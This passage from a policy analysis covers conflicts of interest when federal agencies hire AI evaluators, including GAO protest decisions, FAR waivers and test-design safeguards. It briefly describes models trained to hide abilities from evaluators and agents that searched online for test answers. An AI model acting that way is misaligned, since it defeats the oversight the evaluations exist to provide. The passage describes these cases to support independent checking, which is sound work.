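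A shorter bar would be cheaper but less effective. If it ended when the agency accepted the report, the evaluator could go easy on the developer and sign a contract with it the next day. A bar lasting a year or two after the report would make that reward more distant and less certain, but couldn't remove it. The restriction should also cover affiliates and subcontractors. The proposed federal clause would cover affiliates and many subcontractors but exempt subcontracts for commercial services, and some AI testing companies might argue that their work qualifies for the exemption.

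### When a developer buys into an evaluator

A change in ownership can also create a conflict. In June 2025 Meta, which builds its own AI models, paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but kept a seat on Scale's board. The Defense Department had hired Scale in 2024 to develop ways of testing language models, and the Commerce Department's testing center had made it an outside evaluator in February 2025. The center was still working with Scale on the chemistry benchmark in 2026.

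Scale had developer clients before the deal, but afterward its largest owner, Meta, was itself a developer. This gave Scale an interest in good results for Meta's models and possibly in poor results for competitors' models. The two companies may not be affiliates under the FAR, which defines affiliation by whether one company controls or can control the other, because Meta's shares reportedly carried no votes. But a firm can have a conflict without being an affiliate, and a $14.3 billion stake is hard to dismiss as a source of one. Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, reportedly cut back their work with it after the deal. Rivals that will not trust a company with their data are unlikely to trust it with an unreleased model, so the purchase may have reduced Scale's access to models as well as its impartiality.

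An agency could miss a change in a contractor's ownership. When a company sells a government contract to another company, the government normally has to approve the transfer. It usually doesn't have to approve an investor's purchase of shares in the contractor, because the contractor is still legally the same company. The contract therefore needs a clause that requires notice of ownership changes and lets the agency stop conflicted work.

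The notice should come early. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2010) describes two GAO decisions of February 2010 in which negotiations over a possible acquisition were enough to create a conflict. An evaluator in talks to sell itself to OpenAI would have a strong reason not to embarrass OpenAI, even if the talks later failed. It makes sense that a possible purchase can create a conflict while a possible sale does not cure one, though firms may find this unfair. The prospect of a deal can influence people long before the deal closes, and the old owner's influence lasts until it does.

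Developers have bought or hired from other testing businesses since the Scale deal. In August 2025, Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, which made tools for evaluating AI applications. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software looks for security weaknesses in AI systems. Both served mainly business customers, so the loss to government testing was probably small. But a clause about share purchases could fail in a case like Humanloop's, where a developer hires the evaluation team without buying the company. The agency would then have a contract with a firm that no longer has the people it wanted. The clause should name key staff and require notice if they leave for a developer.

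### Whether a divested evaluator could still do the work

TASC kept its expertise when Northrop Grumman sold it, because that expertise came from its employees and their knowledge of government programs. The government also controlled access to most of what they studied. An AI developer's evaluators depend much more on their parent company's engineers, tools and computing. A sale would cut them off from these resources, as a strict firewall might, and their advantage could fade within a few model generations. Some evaluators would refuse to join the new company, particularly if they had to give up valuable stock.

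After a divestiture, the evaluator would find it harder to keep access to its former parent's models. The former parent could promise access by contract, but the evaluator would then depend on a continuing supply agreement, the kind of tie a clean divestiture is supposed to end. The government could reduce that dependence by negotiating access itself, as it could for a subcontractor. But divestiture might make other developers more willing to give the evaluator access, since a competitor would no longer own it.

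The new company would also need customers. If the government offered only occasional contracts, the company would probably sell its services to AI developers, including its former parent, and would soon have the same conflict as any other commercial tester. Several years of guaranteed federal work could prevent this, but the government now spends very little on AI evaluation. TASC's revenue in 2009 was about 160 times the Commerce center's appropriation for 2026. An AI developer would also have less reason to divest than Northrop Grumman had, because it would be giving up a team it needs for its own products in exchange for a few small contracts, while Northrop Grumman had a billion-dollar business threatened by the conflict rules.

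An agency can more realistically ask for divestiture from a testing company with a small consulting arm, or from an investor with a modest stake, than from a frontier developer, which would probably refuse. A testing company that earns a tenth of its income from advising developers could sell that business and remain much the same company.

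## Reducing reliance on the contractor's judgment

If an evaluator will not give up the business that creates its conflict, the agency can try to limit how much that business affects the result. The conflict does less harm if the evaluator has few choices to make, or if officials are likely to notice bad ones.

The January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register recommends two ways to rely less on a contractor's judgment. An agency can write a work statement that does not call for subjective judgment, and it can get advice from more than one contractor. Nothing in subpart 9.5 stops a contracting officer from doing either now.

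The proposal lists "evaluation", along with recommendations, analysis and planning, among the tasks that could require subjective judgment. But an evaluation of an AI model consists of many smaller tasks, and running a fixed set of problems takes much less judgment than choosing the problems. Under the proposal, officers would weigh how much judgment a contract requires and whether the agency has effective oversight controls, such as a plan to monitor the work after award.

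### When agency review counts as mitigation

GAO held in *Safal Partners, Inc* (15 January 2019) that a contractor that gives advice can have a conflict of interest even if the agency has other sources and makes the final decision. WestEd monitored charter-school grants for the Department of Education and recommended technical assistance for particular grantees. It then joined a team that would provide such assistance, so it could recommend work for itself. The contracting officer answered that the department made all the final decisions, and agencies often argue that a contractor's bias does not matter for this reason. GAO rejected that argument and upheld the protest.

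The Army made a similar argument in GAO's *DirectViz Solutions, LLC* (2025). It had chosen Peraton, for about $225 million, to provide cybersecurity and IT support to its Global Cyber Center. Peraton already supported Army Cyber Command, the headquarters above the center. In that role, it helped write procedures the center had to follow. It might also have to report whether an outage at the center under Peraton's management was serious enough to escalate.

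The contracting officer investigated twice and found no conflict, partly because officials would approve Peraton's work. GAO upheld the protest on 11 June 2025. It ruled that official approval "does not inherently mitigate the risk" of biased advice. It also faulted the officer for relying on general assurances from Peraton and two officials without comparing the two work statements. For example, Peraton had told the Army that government personnel were responsible for intelligence support to the center, but Peraton's own task order gave it that job. GAO thought it irrelevant that different contracting offices managed the two orders.

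Less than six weeks earlier, on 2 May, GAO had accepted government review as part of a mitigation plan in *Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2025). The Air Force was buying prototypes of a mobile command post, and one bidder, SAIC, was already integrating the command software that would become a key part of the system. The Air Force expected the winner to advise it on the risks of combining the software with the command post, and SAIC might judge its own software too leniently.

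The contracting officer acknowledged this risk. The Air Force's engineering plan included six design reviews that would serve as "decision gates" as the design developed. The Air Force kept control of technical direction and final approval of SAIC's recommendations. It also changed the competition so that the government would supply the software and no bidder could use it to satisfy a requirement. Lockheed Martin cited Safal, but GAO denied the protest because the Air Force had analyzed the conflict in detail and had not relied on government control alone.

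Lawyers writing for Inside Government Contracts conclude from the two 2025 decisions that final approval can be part of a mitigation plan but is generally not enough alone. The facts support a more specific test of whether the agency recognized the conflict and planned its own checks on the contractor's advice. The Air Force had compared SAIC's two jobs, and it planned to examine the design several times while it could still change, using technical data as well as SAIC's advice. It had also removed one way for SAIC to benefit. In DirectViz, the Army did none of this and had decided that there was no conflict, which made it hard for officials to guard against one.

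The review also has to cover all the conflicted work. In the Solutions71 case, an independent organization retested the code that Diné Source had checked for its sister company, and the Air Force gave final approval. GAO still found the Air Force's analysis inadequate, because it covered only the code testing and not Diné Source's recommendations. An agency could make the same mistake with an AI evaluation if it automated the scoring but let the evaluator write the conclusions.

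An agency has less to review if the contractor mostly reports facts that others can easily confirm, such as missed deadlines. Shortly before Safal, GAO accepted mitigation for New Wave, which monitored other contractors for the federal Medicare agency. According to Inside Government Contracts (2019), New Wave reported scheduling problems but did not rate anyone's performance, and it risked a poor assessment itself if its reports were inaccurate.

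An officer can learn from these decisions what GAO is likely to accept, but not what works. GAO decided the Lockheed protest before the Air Force had chosen a winner, when nobody yet knew whether the six design reviews would catch biased advice.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide better evidence on whether checking works. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomized experiment with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

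Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported it to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

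The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter received 35,000, and the rest received 40,000.

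Near the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors at these plants had reported that 7 percent of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. The auditors had reported 73 percent of readings just below the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it), while the colleges found 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

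The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. The same firms reported higher pollution under the new system, so it had not simply attracted more honest auditors. These firms were still selling audits directly to other plants, which put them in a similar position to an AI evaluator with developer clients. The experiment suggests that such an evaluator might report more honestly on a government contract with the right terms.

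The result is hard to apply to a federal contract because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not separate their effects. An agency already chooses and pays its evaluator, so it has much of what random assignment and central payment were meant to achieve. It would add only the repeat checks and the accuracy pay, and the evidence for those alone is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. They also found tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a recent check at one of their plants.

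Gujarat's auditors also had hundreds of potential clients, so losing one plant's business cost them little. An AI evaluator may hope for years of business from the developer whose model it is testing, and it has only a few other frontier developers to sell to.

The experiment differs from AI evaluation most in what the auditors were measuring. A college could sample the same chimney and compare the two readings, but no instrument measures the most a model could do in skilled hands. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repeat checks, combined with better incentives, can reduce false reporting of measurements, but weak evidence about an evaluator that reports every score accurately without trying very hard to find out what the model can do.

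### A model test with fewer choices

Suppose an agency wants to know whether an unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks, and the best available evaluator has the developer as a client. The agency could have its own staff or a firm without the conflict write 200 automatically scored problems. Before the evaluator sees the model, the agency would also set the score at which it would treat the model as dangerous, the tools the model could use, and how many attempts it would get at each problem.

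The number of attempts a model gets can greatly affect its results. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 40 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty. An evaluator who chose the number of attempts after seeing early results could make the same model look harmless or dangerous without falsifying anything.

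The scoring rules need checking too. In 2025 Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues examined widely used tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. One customer-service test counted empty responses as successes, and an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of its airline tasks. A fixed rule therefore moves the judgment to the person who writes it. This is still an improvement, because that person need not have a conflict of interest and others can examine the rule before anyone knows whom it will favor.

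The evaluator should give the government a full transcript of every attempt, including those it abandoned or considered faulty. Each transcript should contain the instructions, the model's output and the commands the model ran. Ideally, the testing software would send the transcripts to the agency during the test, so that the evaluator could not leave any out.

Transcripts can reveal problems that scores don't show. In 2025 a team led by Princeton researchers ran AI agents 21,730 times and used language models to search the transcripts. Some agents had looked for the test online instead of solving the problem. An agency could search its transcripts the same way, though it should not use a model from the developer under test. The developer may object that transcripts expose trade secrets, so the agency should settle this when it negotiates access.

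With the transcripts, officials can score the answers again, but they cannot tell whether the model would have done better if the evaluator had set it up properly. To find out, they need to run some of the problems themselves. As in Gujarat, the agency could repeat a random 20 percent, or 40 of the 200 problems, choosing them only after the evaluator has submitted its results. If the evaluator had recorded false results for ten problems, the sample would include at least one of them about 90 percent of the time.

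But a model can solve a problem one day and fail it the next, so a single mismatch proves little. Comparing average scores is more reliable, although a model that solves 30 percent of such problems in the long run could easily score between 23 and 37 percent on a sample of 40. A check of this size would probably catch a large distortion but could miss a small one. The agency can reduce the effect of chance by running each problem several times, which need not be expensive. The Princeton-led team's runs cost about $40,000 in total, though long cyberattack tests on a frontier model could cost much more. The developer would also have to keep the same version of the model available until the agency finished.

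The evaluator's fee should not depend on whether the model passes, but it can depend on accuracy. Gujarat's auditors earned more when their readings matched the colleges', whether those readings were high or low. With a flat fee, an evaluator can keep more of the money by doing less work, so the contract should pay for computing separately and set a minimum amount of expert time. Even then, a $50,000 accuracy bonus would do little to influence a company that earns $4 million a year from the developer.

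A second evaluator can help with work that fixed rules do not cover well, but it adds less if the two firms are likely to make the same mistakes. Two companies that depend on the same developer, for example, could agree and both be too lenient. The agency should look for a second firm with different clients and have each firm finish its report before seeing the other's. If the firms disagree, officials at least know where to look more closely.

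### Where judgment remains

As with the test questions, officials should not let an evaluator with a developer client decide which dangers to test for. They can get help with that decision from intelligence staff and independent subject specialists.

It is harder to reduce reliance on the evaluator's judgment in drawing out a model's full ability, because this skill is often what the agency is paying for. The evaluator tries different instructions, tools and sometimes extra training until the model stops improving. A work statement can require a minimum effort, but it cannot list an approach that nobody has thought of yet. Nor is it enough to require the highest settings, because the Princeton-led team found that having a model reason for longer often failed to improve its accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The Transluce finding that models respond differently to different users suggests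 that two honest evaluators could also get different results.

If the evaluator gave the model poor instructions, the agency won't learn much by repeating the tests with the same instructions, because the model will probably do badly both times. The agency's staff would have to try to improve on the evaluator's methods, at least for a few problems.

Some steps that now depend on the evaluator's judgment could become fixed requirements. In a 2025 exercise led by Britain's AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training a model on a single correct example did consistently bring out the hidden ability, so an agency could require that step in every test. The agency would need the developer's permission to train the model, and an improvement after training would not prove that the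 model had been hiding an ability, because the training sometimes improved ordinary models too.

The agency could also test the evaluator's effort directly. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying for monitoring occasionally changes the conditions in secret to see whether the monitor reports it. In an AI evaluation, the agency could include a model it had trained to hide a particular ability. An evaluator who missed the ability would have either too little skill or too little motivation. However, the evaluator might recognize that the planted model was not its client's and try harder with it.

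The agency could also treat the evaluator's positive and negative findings differently. If the evaluator reports that a model broke into a test network, officials can read the transcript, look for improper hints and repeat the attack, but they have much less to check if it reports that the model could not break in. The agency could therefore let a conflicted evaluator search for dangers beyond the fixed test and act on any that officials confirm, while giving little weight to its failure to find more. This would be a sensible way to use a rival developer's skills, if the developer under test allowed it. It would also let a good evaluator follow an unexpected lead, which a rigid work statement might prevent.

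Interpreting the results takes judgment too. Setting a pass mark in advance stops officials and evaluators from adjusting it to suit the result, but the mark can turn out to be wrong. A model might score below the mark overall and still solve the few problems that matter most in a real attack. The evaluator should report what happened and leave the conclusion to officials, who should be free to depart from the pass mark if they record their reasons.

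### The staff an agency needs to check the work

To check an evaluation this way, an agency needs people who can run the testing software, recognize a badly set-up test from its transcripts and understand the statistics. It also needs a specialist in the danger being tested. For a cyberattack evaluation, the specialist must be able to tell whether a model failed because the problem was too hard or because the evaluator had not given it a standard tool.

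Re-marking answers and repeating 40 problems takes far less work than running a whole evaluation, so a small team could do it. Judging whether the evaluator got the model to perform as well as it can takes almost as much skill as running the evaluation. An agency with enough people to check that thoroughly might not need the contractor. In practice, the agency will probably have only a few experts to examine the evaluator's most important choices, perhaps borrowed from a national laboratory or, if it can spare them, from CAISI.

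The contracting officer should identify the reviewers before relying on them in a mitigation plan. The plan should name them, set aside time for them, and specify when they will examine the work and what they can reject. At least one review should happen while there is still time to run more tests. If the only reviewer is an official who reads and signs the final report, the agency has little more than the kind of approval that GAO found inadequate in DirectViz.

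## Waiving a conflict under FAR 9.503

Even if an agency puts an evaluator behind a firewall, gives some of its tasks to another firm and reruns some of its tests, the agency may still have to trust the evaluator's judgment about how rigorously to test a model. If no better evaluator is available, the contracting officer can go without the evaluation or ask a senior official for a waiver under FAR 9.503.

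A waiver removes the legal obstacle to an award but does not change the evaluator's interests. A testing company that earns $4 million a year from a developer has the same reason to go easy on the developer's model after an official signs the waiver. The quality of a waiver therefore depends on how carefully the official analyzed the conflict, and section 9.503 requires very little analysis.

### What section 9.503 requires

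GAO quoted all three sentences of FAR 9.503 in a 2018 decision reproduced by Wifcon. *FAR Overhaul* keeps a waiver section under the same number.

Only the agency head or a designee may grant a waiver, and the agency head may not delegate the power below the head of the contracting activity. The officer who chose the evaluator can request a waiver, but the decision belongs to someone else in the buying organization who has less invested in that contract. The head of the contracting activity is responsible for late contracts as well as bad ones, and will probably know little about AI testing beyond what the request explains. Departments can add conditions in their own supplements to the FAR, so the officer needs to check those too.

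The waiver power covers "any general rule or procedure of this subpart". An official could use it to set aside the principle against conflicting roles in 9.505(a), or the ban in 9.505-3 on evaluating a competitor's offer without safeguards. It does not cover rules found elsewhere, such as the requirement in section 35.017 that federally funded research centers be free of conflicts, so a waiver under 9.503 would not excuse a national laboratory from it. A waiver also cannot release an evaluator from a nondisclosure agreement with a developer, or make a developer give its model to an evaluator it distrusts.

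A waiver request must be in writing and must "set forth the extent of the conflict", but the FAR does not explain how much detail this takes. A useful request would name the developer whose model the firm will test and give the share of the firm's income that comes from that developer. It would also list the tasks in which a lenient choice would be hard to detect and describe what the agency has already done about them. The approving official would learn almost nothing from a statement that an evaluator "has commercial relationships in the AI industry". Section 9.504 requires the contract file to include the request and the decision.

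The official must also determine that applying the rule would not be in the government's interest. The section lists no factors for deciding this. The need to test a model for dangerous capabilities before its release would be a good reason for a waiver, but an agency could also cite the cost and delay of running the competition again.

Section 9.503 does not require the agency to look for another firm, reduce the conflict first, set an end date or publish the waiver. Federal law separately requires the usual market research and, for most contracts awarded without competition, a written justification that the agency generally has to publish. An agency that holds a competition and picks a conflicted bidder does not need this justification.

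For AI evaluation, the most serious omission seems to be publication of the waiver. Officials at another agency might rely on a firm's finding that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, and never learn that the model's developer was the firm's client.

### Three waivers that survived protests

In 2013 the Marine Corps used a waiver to save a task order award it was at risk of losing. AT&T Government Solutions had protested the award, arguing that the winner had a conflict. Walsh reports in *“Waive” Goodbye to OCIs?* (2013) that a GAO attorney indicated GAO would probably uphold the protest, because the Marine Corps had not meaningfully considered whether the winner had unequal access to information and impaired objectivity.

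The head of the contracting activity then waived the rules on day 97 of the protest, three days before GAO's deadline for a decision. This official considered the risk of any conflict "negligible to non-existent". On 30 January 2013 GAO dismissed the protest as academic, since the rules in dispute no longer applied to the purchase. GAO never decided whether the official was right about the risk. The waiver had not improved the agency's investigation, but the outcome of the protest no longer depended on it.

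In a larger case five years later, US Special Operations Command chose Jacobs Technology for a $779 million task order that would combine several information technology contracts. Jacobs and the two losing bidders, CACI and General Dynamics One Source, already held some of those contracts. Lynch and Wierzba, in *GAO Lets Stand an Agency's OCI Waivers*, explain that the protesters alleged all three types of conflict. Jacobs had advised the command on the other contractors' performance, which could impair its objectivity. Its advice might have shaped the solicitation, and it had allegedly seen its competitors' confidential prices.

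After the first protests, the command investigated and concluded that Jacobs had no disqualifying conflict. The contracting officer requested a waiver anyway, to cover any "residual" conflict, and the command again awarded the order to Jacobs. When the losing bidders challenged the waiver, the officer requested a second one. Seiden (2018) reports in *If Agencies Can Waive Conflicts of Interest, Why Don't They?* that the stated reason was that including an experienced contractor like Jacobs would enhance the competition.

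GAO rejected every challenge on 5 January 2018. It held that an agency can waive a conflict without admitting that one exists. It also saw no need to decide whether the investigation had been reasonable, because the waiver rested on a separate finding about the government's interest. The protesters argued that the command's reasons were inadequate or contrary to the government's interest, but GAO treated this as mere disagreement with a judgment that the FAR leaves to the agency. The FAR also sets no deadline for a waiver, so the command could issue one after the protesters had suffered competitive harm.

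The decision weakens an otherwise useful remedy, the bar on future contracts. A clause in one of Jacobs' earlier contracts had made the firm ineligible for this kind of follow-on work because of what it would learn about other contractors. GAO let the command waive that clause too. Such a bar works only if the firm expects it to hold. If the agency can waive it later, an evaluator that has made itself hard to replace may reasonably expect a waiver.

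The third case, *Dell Services Federal Government* (12 October 2018), shows most clearly what GAO looks for in a waiver. Dell's federal services company ran computer systems for the Education Department under a contract called EDUCATE. From February 2011 to May 2016, a man GAO calls Mr. Y managed another firm's independent checks on Dell's work. He saw Dell's proposals, performance reports, analyses of failures and records of internal discussions about its performance. He later helped a competitor, SRA, prepare its bid for PIVOT, a group of new contracts. The department issued the first PIVOT solicitation about six months after his job checking Dell's work ended.

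GAO upheld Dell's first protest over Mr. Y because the department had considered only whether he gave SRA Dell's proprietary information, not whether the other nonpublic information he had seen could give SRA an unfair advantage. The department then issued a waiver. Dell protested again, arguing that the department had not investigated further and so could not know the extent of the conflict.

This time GAO denied the protest. The waiver listed the kinds of information Mr. Y had seen, acknowledged that they "would have provided some advantage to SRA", and discussed three other people who might have had similar access. It concluded that the conflict was not significant because the new contracts were fundamentally different from EDUCATE. GAO said its review covers only whether a waiver is in writing, states the extent of the conflict and has the right official's approval. Nobody disputed the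 first or third, and GAO found the waiver covered every concern raised in the earlier protests.

GAO reviews a waiver much less strictly than a mitigation plan, which agencies have often failed to defend. It does not judge whether the waiver was wise. GAO explained in *MCR Federal* (2010) that it will not make its own determination when a regulation leaves a decision to agency officials.

The requirement to state the extent of the conflict still matters. Dell had no concerns beyond those in the waiver, but another protester might. For example, if an agency knew that an AI evaluator needed a developer's approval to publish, and its waiver mentioned only the fees the developer paid, a protester could argue that the waiver was incomplete. An agency is legally safer if it describes a conflict fully than if it plays the conflict down. However, a waiver can disclose only what the agency knows,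 and GAO does not seem to require a new investigation.

These precedents fit the thin-market argument poorly. The Marine Corps official thought the risk was negligible, Special Operations Command thought Jacobs had no disqualifying conflict, and the Education Department thought the conflict in its case was insignificant. None of the three agencies acknowledged a serious conflict and accepted it because no other firm could do the work. The Jacobs waiver came closest, since it relied on the company's experience, but the protesters had experience with the same systems.

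The Dell case also involved only unequal access to information. The competitor harmed by that access could protest, unlike most people who would rely on a biased AI evaluation.

A losing bidder can sometimes challenge a waiver in the Court of Federal Claims instead, which can set aside arbitrary agency decisions and could examine the agency's reasons more closely. But Congress lets only GAO hear most protests over task orders, and only when the order is above a certain value, which has been $10 million for civilian agencies. Many AI evaluations would cost less than that, so an agency that ordered one under an existing contract might waive a conflict without anyone being able to challenge it.

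### Why agencies seldom waive conflicts

Lawyers in the field describe waivers as rare. Lynch and Wierzba say agencies use them sparingly. Walsh notes that for years GAO reminded agencies that had lost protests that they could waive the conflict, but agencies avoided doing so.

These impressions probably come mostly from protests. An agency does not have to publish a waiver, so outsiders tend to learn of one when a losing bidder challenges it. If only one firm can do the evaluation, there may be no losing bidder. So the rarity of waivers in protest decisions is weak evidence of how often agencies use them when few firms can do the work.

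Keith Szeliga, who wrote the 2006 lawyer's guide, gave Seiden three reasons for the reluctance. Most contracting officials believe the conflict rules protect the integrity of procurement and help the government get good value. They also worry that frequent waivers would look irregular and lead to new limits on the power to waive. And they rarely need a waiver, because an officer can usually find that a conflict does not exist, is not significant, or can be mitigated well enough to award the contract to the preferred firm.

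The last reason is much less persuasive for AI evaluation, where firewalls and recusal often leave the main conflict in place. An officer who takes GAO's decisions seriously will more often have to choose between a waiver and another evaluator. The fear of looking irregular may also be weaker, because few people would see a waiver for a classified test.

Lawrence Prosen, another procurement lawyer, criticized the Jacobs decision for making it easier to avoid the conflict rules. He told Seiden that the government seemed to have done whatever it could to get the result it wanted, when it should have dealt with the conflicts before the award or even earlier. The timing of the waivers supports this criticism, because both the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command turned to waivers after competitors had protested, which makes it hard to believe they weighed the conflict with an open mind.

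An AI evaluation agency has a practical reason to decide on a waiver before testing begins, when it can still adjust the work to limit the evaluator's discretion. A waiver signed during a protest can save the contract, but by then the agency has already chosen the evaluator and probably most of the terms.

### The rewrite that Congress ordered

Officials have been trying to replace these rules for 15 years. An April 2011 proposal would have moved the conflict rules to Part 3 of the FAR, which deals with business ethics. It would also have let agencies accept some impaired-objectivity risks without a formal waiver, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025). The agencies withdrew the proposal in March 2021.

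Congress then passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which became law on 27 December 2022. It required the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, to update the definitions, provide examples and draft standard clauses that agencies could adapt, but it set no new standards itself. The updated regulation would also let contracting officers consider any professional standards that bind a firm. That might help an accounting firm with a long-established code of conduct, but AI evaluation is too new to have a comparable code.

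One of the examples that Congress required is close to AI evaluation. In it, a regulatory agency hires a consulting firm whose employees are also working for a private client that the agency regulates. The example would fit very well if Congress passed one of the bills to create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and that regulator hired a testing company whose staff were also advising OpenAI.

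The council's January 2025 proposal, its response to the law, would create a new subpart 3.12 and leave subpart 9.5 empty. The agency head would keep the power to waive and still could not delegate it below the head of the contracting activity. The Federal Register notice describes two kinds of waiver, one for an existing limit on a firm's future contracts and one for the duty to address conflicts in a particular acquisition. The agency could not issue a waiver for a whole class of contracts. It would also have to explain why other methods of dealing with the conflict would not work, which is the main requirement missing from section 9.503.

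The proposal then stalled. The council left out the new conflict rules when it rewrote Part 3 in 2025 during its overhaul of the whole FAR, and said that later policy would address them, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Releases Revisions to Parts 3, 17, and 45*. A later round of changes to Part 3 also omitted them, and Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* reports that the council planned to address them in a separate rulemaking.

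The law had given the council 18 months, until June 2024. On 20 July 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators wrote to the White House's procurement policy chief to ask why the work was still unfinished and to request a timeline and a list of the remaining steps (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026).

Two months later, on 18 September, the council proposed formal rules for Part 9, which now contains subpart 9.5. The proposal, FAR Case 2026-011, also covers Parts 27 and 47, and comments were due by 19 October. It is part of the general FAR overhaul, and the January 2025 conflict proposal is a separate case, 2023-006. The council has given no date for final rules in the overhaul, but *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* takes the short comment period as a sign that the council wants to move quickly.

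For now, agencies work under their class deviations. The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 09*, for example, remains in effect until the department rescinds it or incorporates it into the regulations. An agency planning an AI evaluation for 2027 should check which text applies when it issues the solicitation, because a final rule could change the requirements for a waiver and who has to sign it.

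### Accepting a risk without a waiver

The January 2025 proposal would also revive a 2011 idea, the acceptable-risk determination, which would let a contracting officer accept the remaining risk of impaired objectivity without asking a senior official for a waiver. The notice presents this as a change from existing case law, under which the officer must find that a conflict has been adequately mitigated.

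| | Waiver under section 9.503 | Waiver under the January 2025 proposal | Acceptable-risk determination under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Agency head or a designee, no lower than the head of the contracting activity | The same | Contracting officer, unless the agency requires higher approval |
| Conflicts covered | All three types | All three types | Impaired objectivity only |
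| Main finding | Applying the rule is not in the government's interest | Other methods of addressing the conflict would not work | The expected benefit outweighs the risk, and the risk is manageable |
| Mitigation | Not required | Agency explains why it is not enough | Officer should combine the determination with other methods, particularly mitigation |

Under the new determination, the officer would have to weigh the risk against the benefit of hiring this particular firm and consider whether the agency could manage the risk. Section 9.503 requires neither step. But the officer who wants the contract could make the decision alone, unless the agency's own procedures prevented it.

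The notice is not entirely clear about how much risk an officer could accept. Under one passage, the officer weighs the expected benefit against the risk, which could justify a large risk if the benefit were larger. Another passage refers to cases in which the risk to performance is low. The difference would matter greatly when there are few evaluators. If a testing company earned half its income from the developer whose model it was testing, an officer could not reasonably call the risk low, but an agency with no other evaluator might still think the test worth having.

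Whether that risk is manageable depends on how the agency plans to use the results. If the company reports a danger in a client's model, the finding is more believable because it goes against the company's interest in pleasing the client. If the company finds nothing, the agency should treat the result as inconclusive. If the agency needs reliable assurance that the model is safe, neither a waiver nor an acceptable-risk determination can provide it.

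The standard of review might also differ. GAO could review an acceptable-risk determination for reasonableness, as it does a contracting officer's other judgments about conflicts. The junior official's decision would then get closer scrutiny than the senior official's waiver, and an agency expecting a protest might prefer the waiver. GAO could instead leave the determination to the agency's discretion, as it does with waivers. The question will remain open until the rule takes effect and a bidder protests.

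The proposal exempts purchases below the simplified acquisition threshold, now $350,000 for most contracts, so some AI evaluations would need neither decision. Subpart 9.5 has no such minimum. A short test of one model could easily cost less than the threshold and still influence a decision about its release. The agencies asked for comments on whether to cover small contracts that lead to larger ones, but a small evaluation can do harm even if it leads to no other contract. For this kind of work, it would be better to base the exemption on the importance of the decision that depends on the test than on the price.

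### When a waiver is better than a weak plan

There is a good argument for using waivers more often and more openly. In the Aetna case, the military health office accepted a weak mitigation plan from Lewin-VHI, apparently in large part because it needed the firm's help. A waiver would have put that need in writing and sent the decision to a senior official. People who used the firm's work might also have treated it with more caution if they had known about the waiver.

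The same story can also support an argument against waivers. An agency under that much pressure would probably have signed a waiver just as readily, and with less work. The weak plan at least gave the losing bidders something to challenge, and GAO eventually found its errors. Under section 9.503, the agency could have described the conflict, cited its need for the firm, and avoided most of that scrutiny. If waivers became routine, evaluators would also have less reason to give up a client or pay for separate staff, because they could expect the government to waive their conflicts.

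The second argument is stronger under the current wording of section 9.503. The section requires an agency to describe the conflict but not to reduce it, and GAO will not check whether the agency could have done more. The main protection has been officials' reluctance to grant waivers, and a shortage of evaluators would put pressure on them to grant more.

An agency can write mitigation measures into the contract and waive only the conflict that remains. If a testing company also works for the model's developer, the contract could require independent test questions, complete transcripts and repeat runs by government staff. The waiver would then cover the discretion the company still has in drawing out the model's best performance. The agency could also make the waiver lapse if the company breaks the mitigation plan or takes on more work from the developer.

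An agency may add protections that section 9.503 does not require. It can limit the waiver to one model and one contract, with an end date. It can record which other evaluators it approached and whether it offered them model access, computing resources and sponsorship for a security clearance. Most usefully, it can attach a short description of the conflict to every copy of the evaluation report, including classified copies, so that readers who never see the contract file know who paid the evaluator.

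These additions would take time, which is a fair objection when a developer plans to release a model within weeks. But the agency can write most of the text in advance, and the Marine Corps got a waiver signed in the last days of a protest. Urgency is also a weaker excuse if the agency repeatedly needs waivers for the same firm.

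## How other fields have handled a shortage of unconflicted experts

If the thin-market argument is right, an agency that turns away conflicted experts should get worse advice or none. The experience of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a partial test, because Congress capped the agency's use of conflicted advisers in 2007 and lifted the cap in 2012, and researchers have studied those advisers' votes in detail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has dealt with a similar shortage under its own conflict-of-interest statute.

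### How conflicted advisers voted

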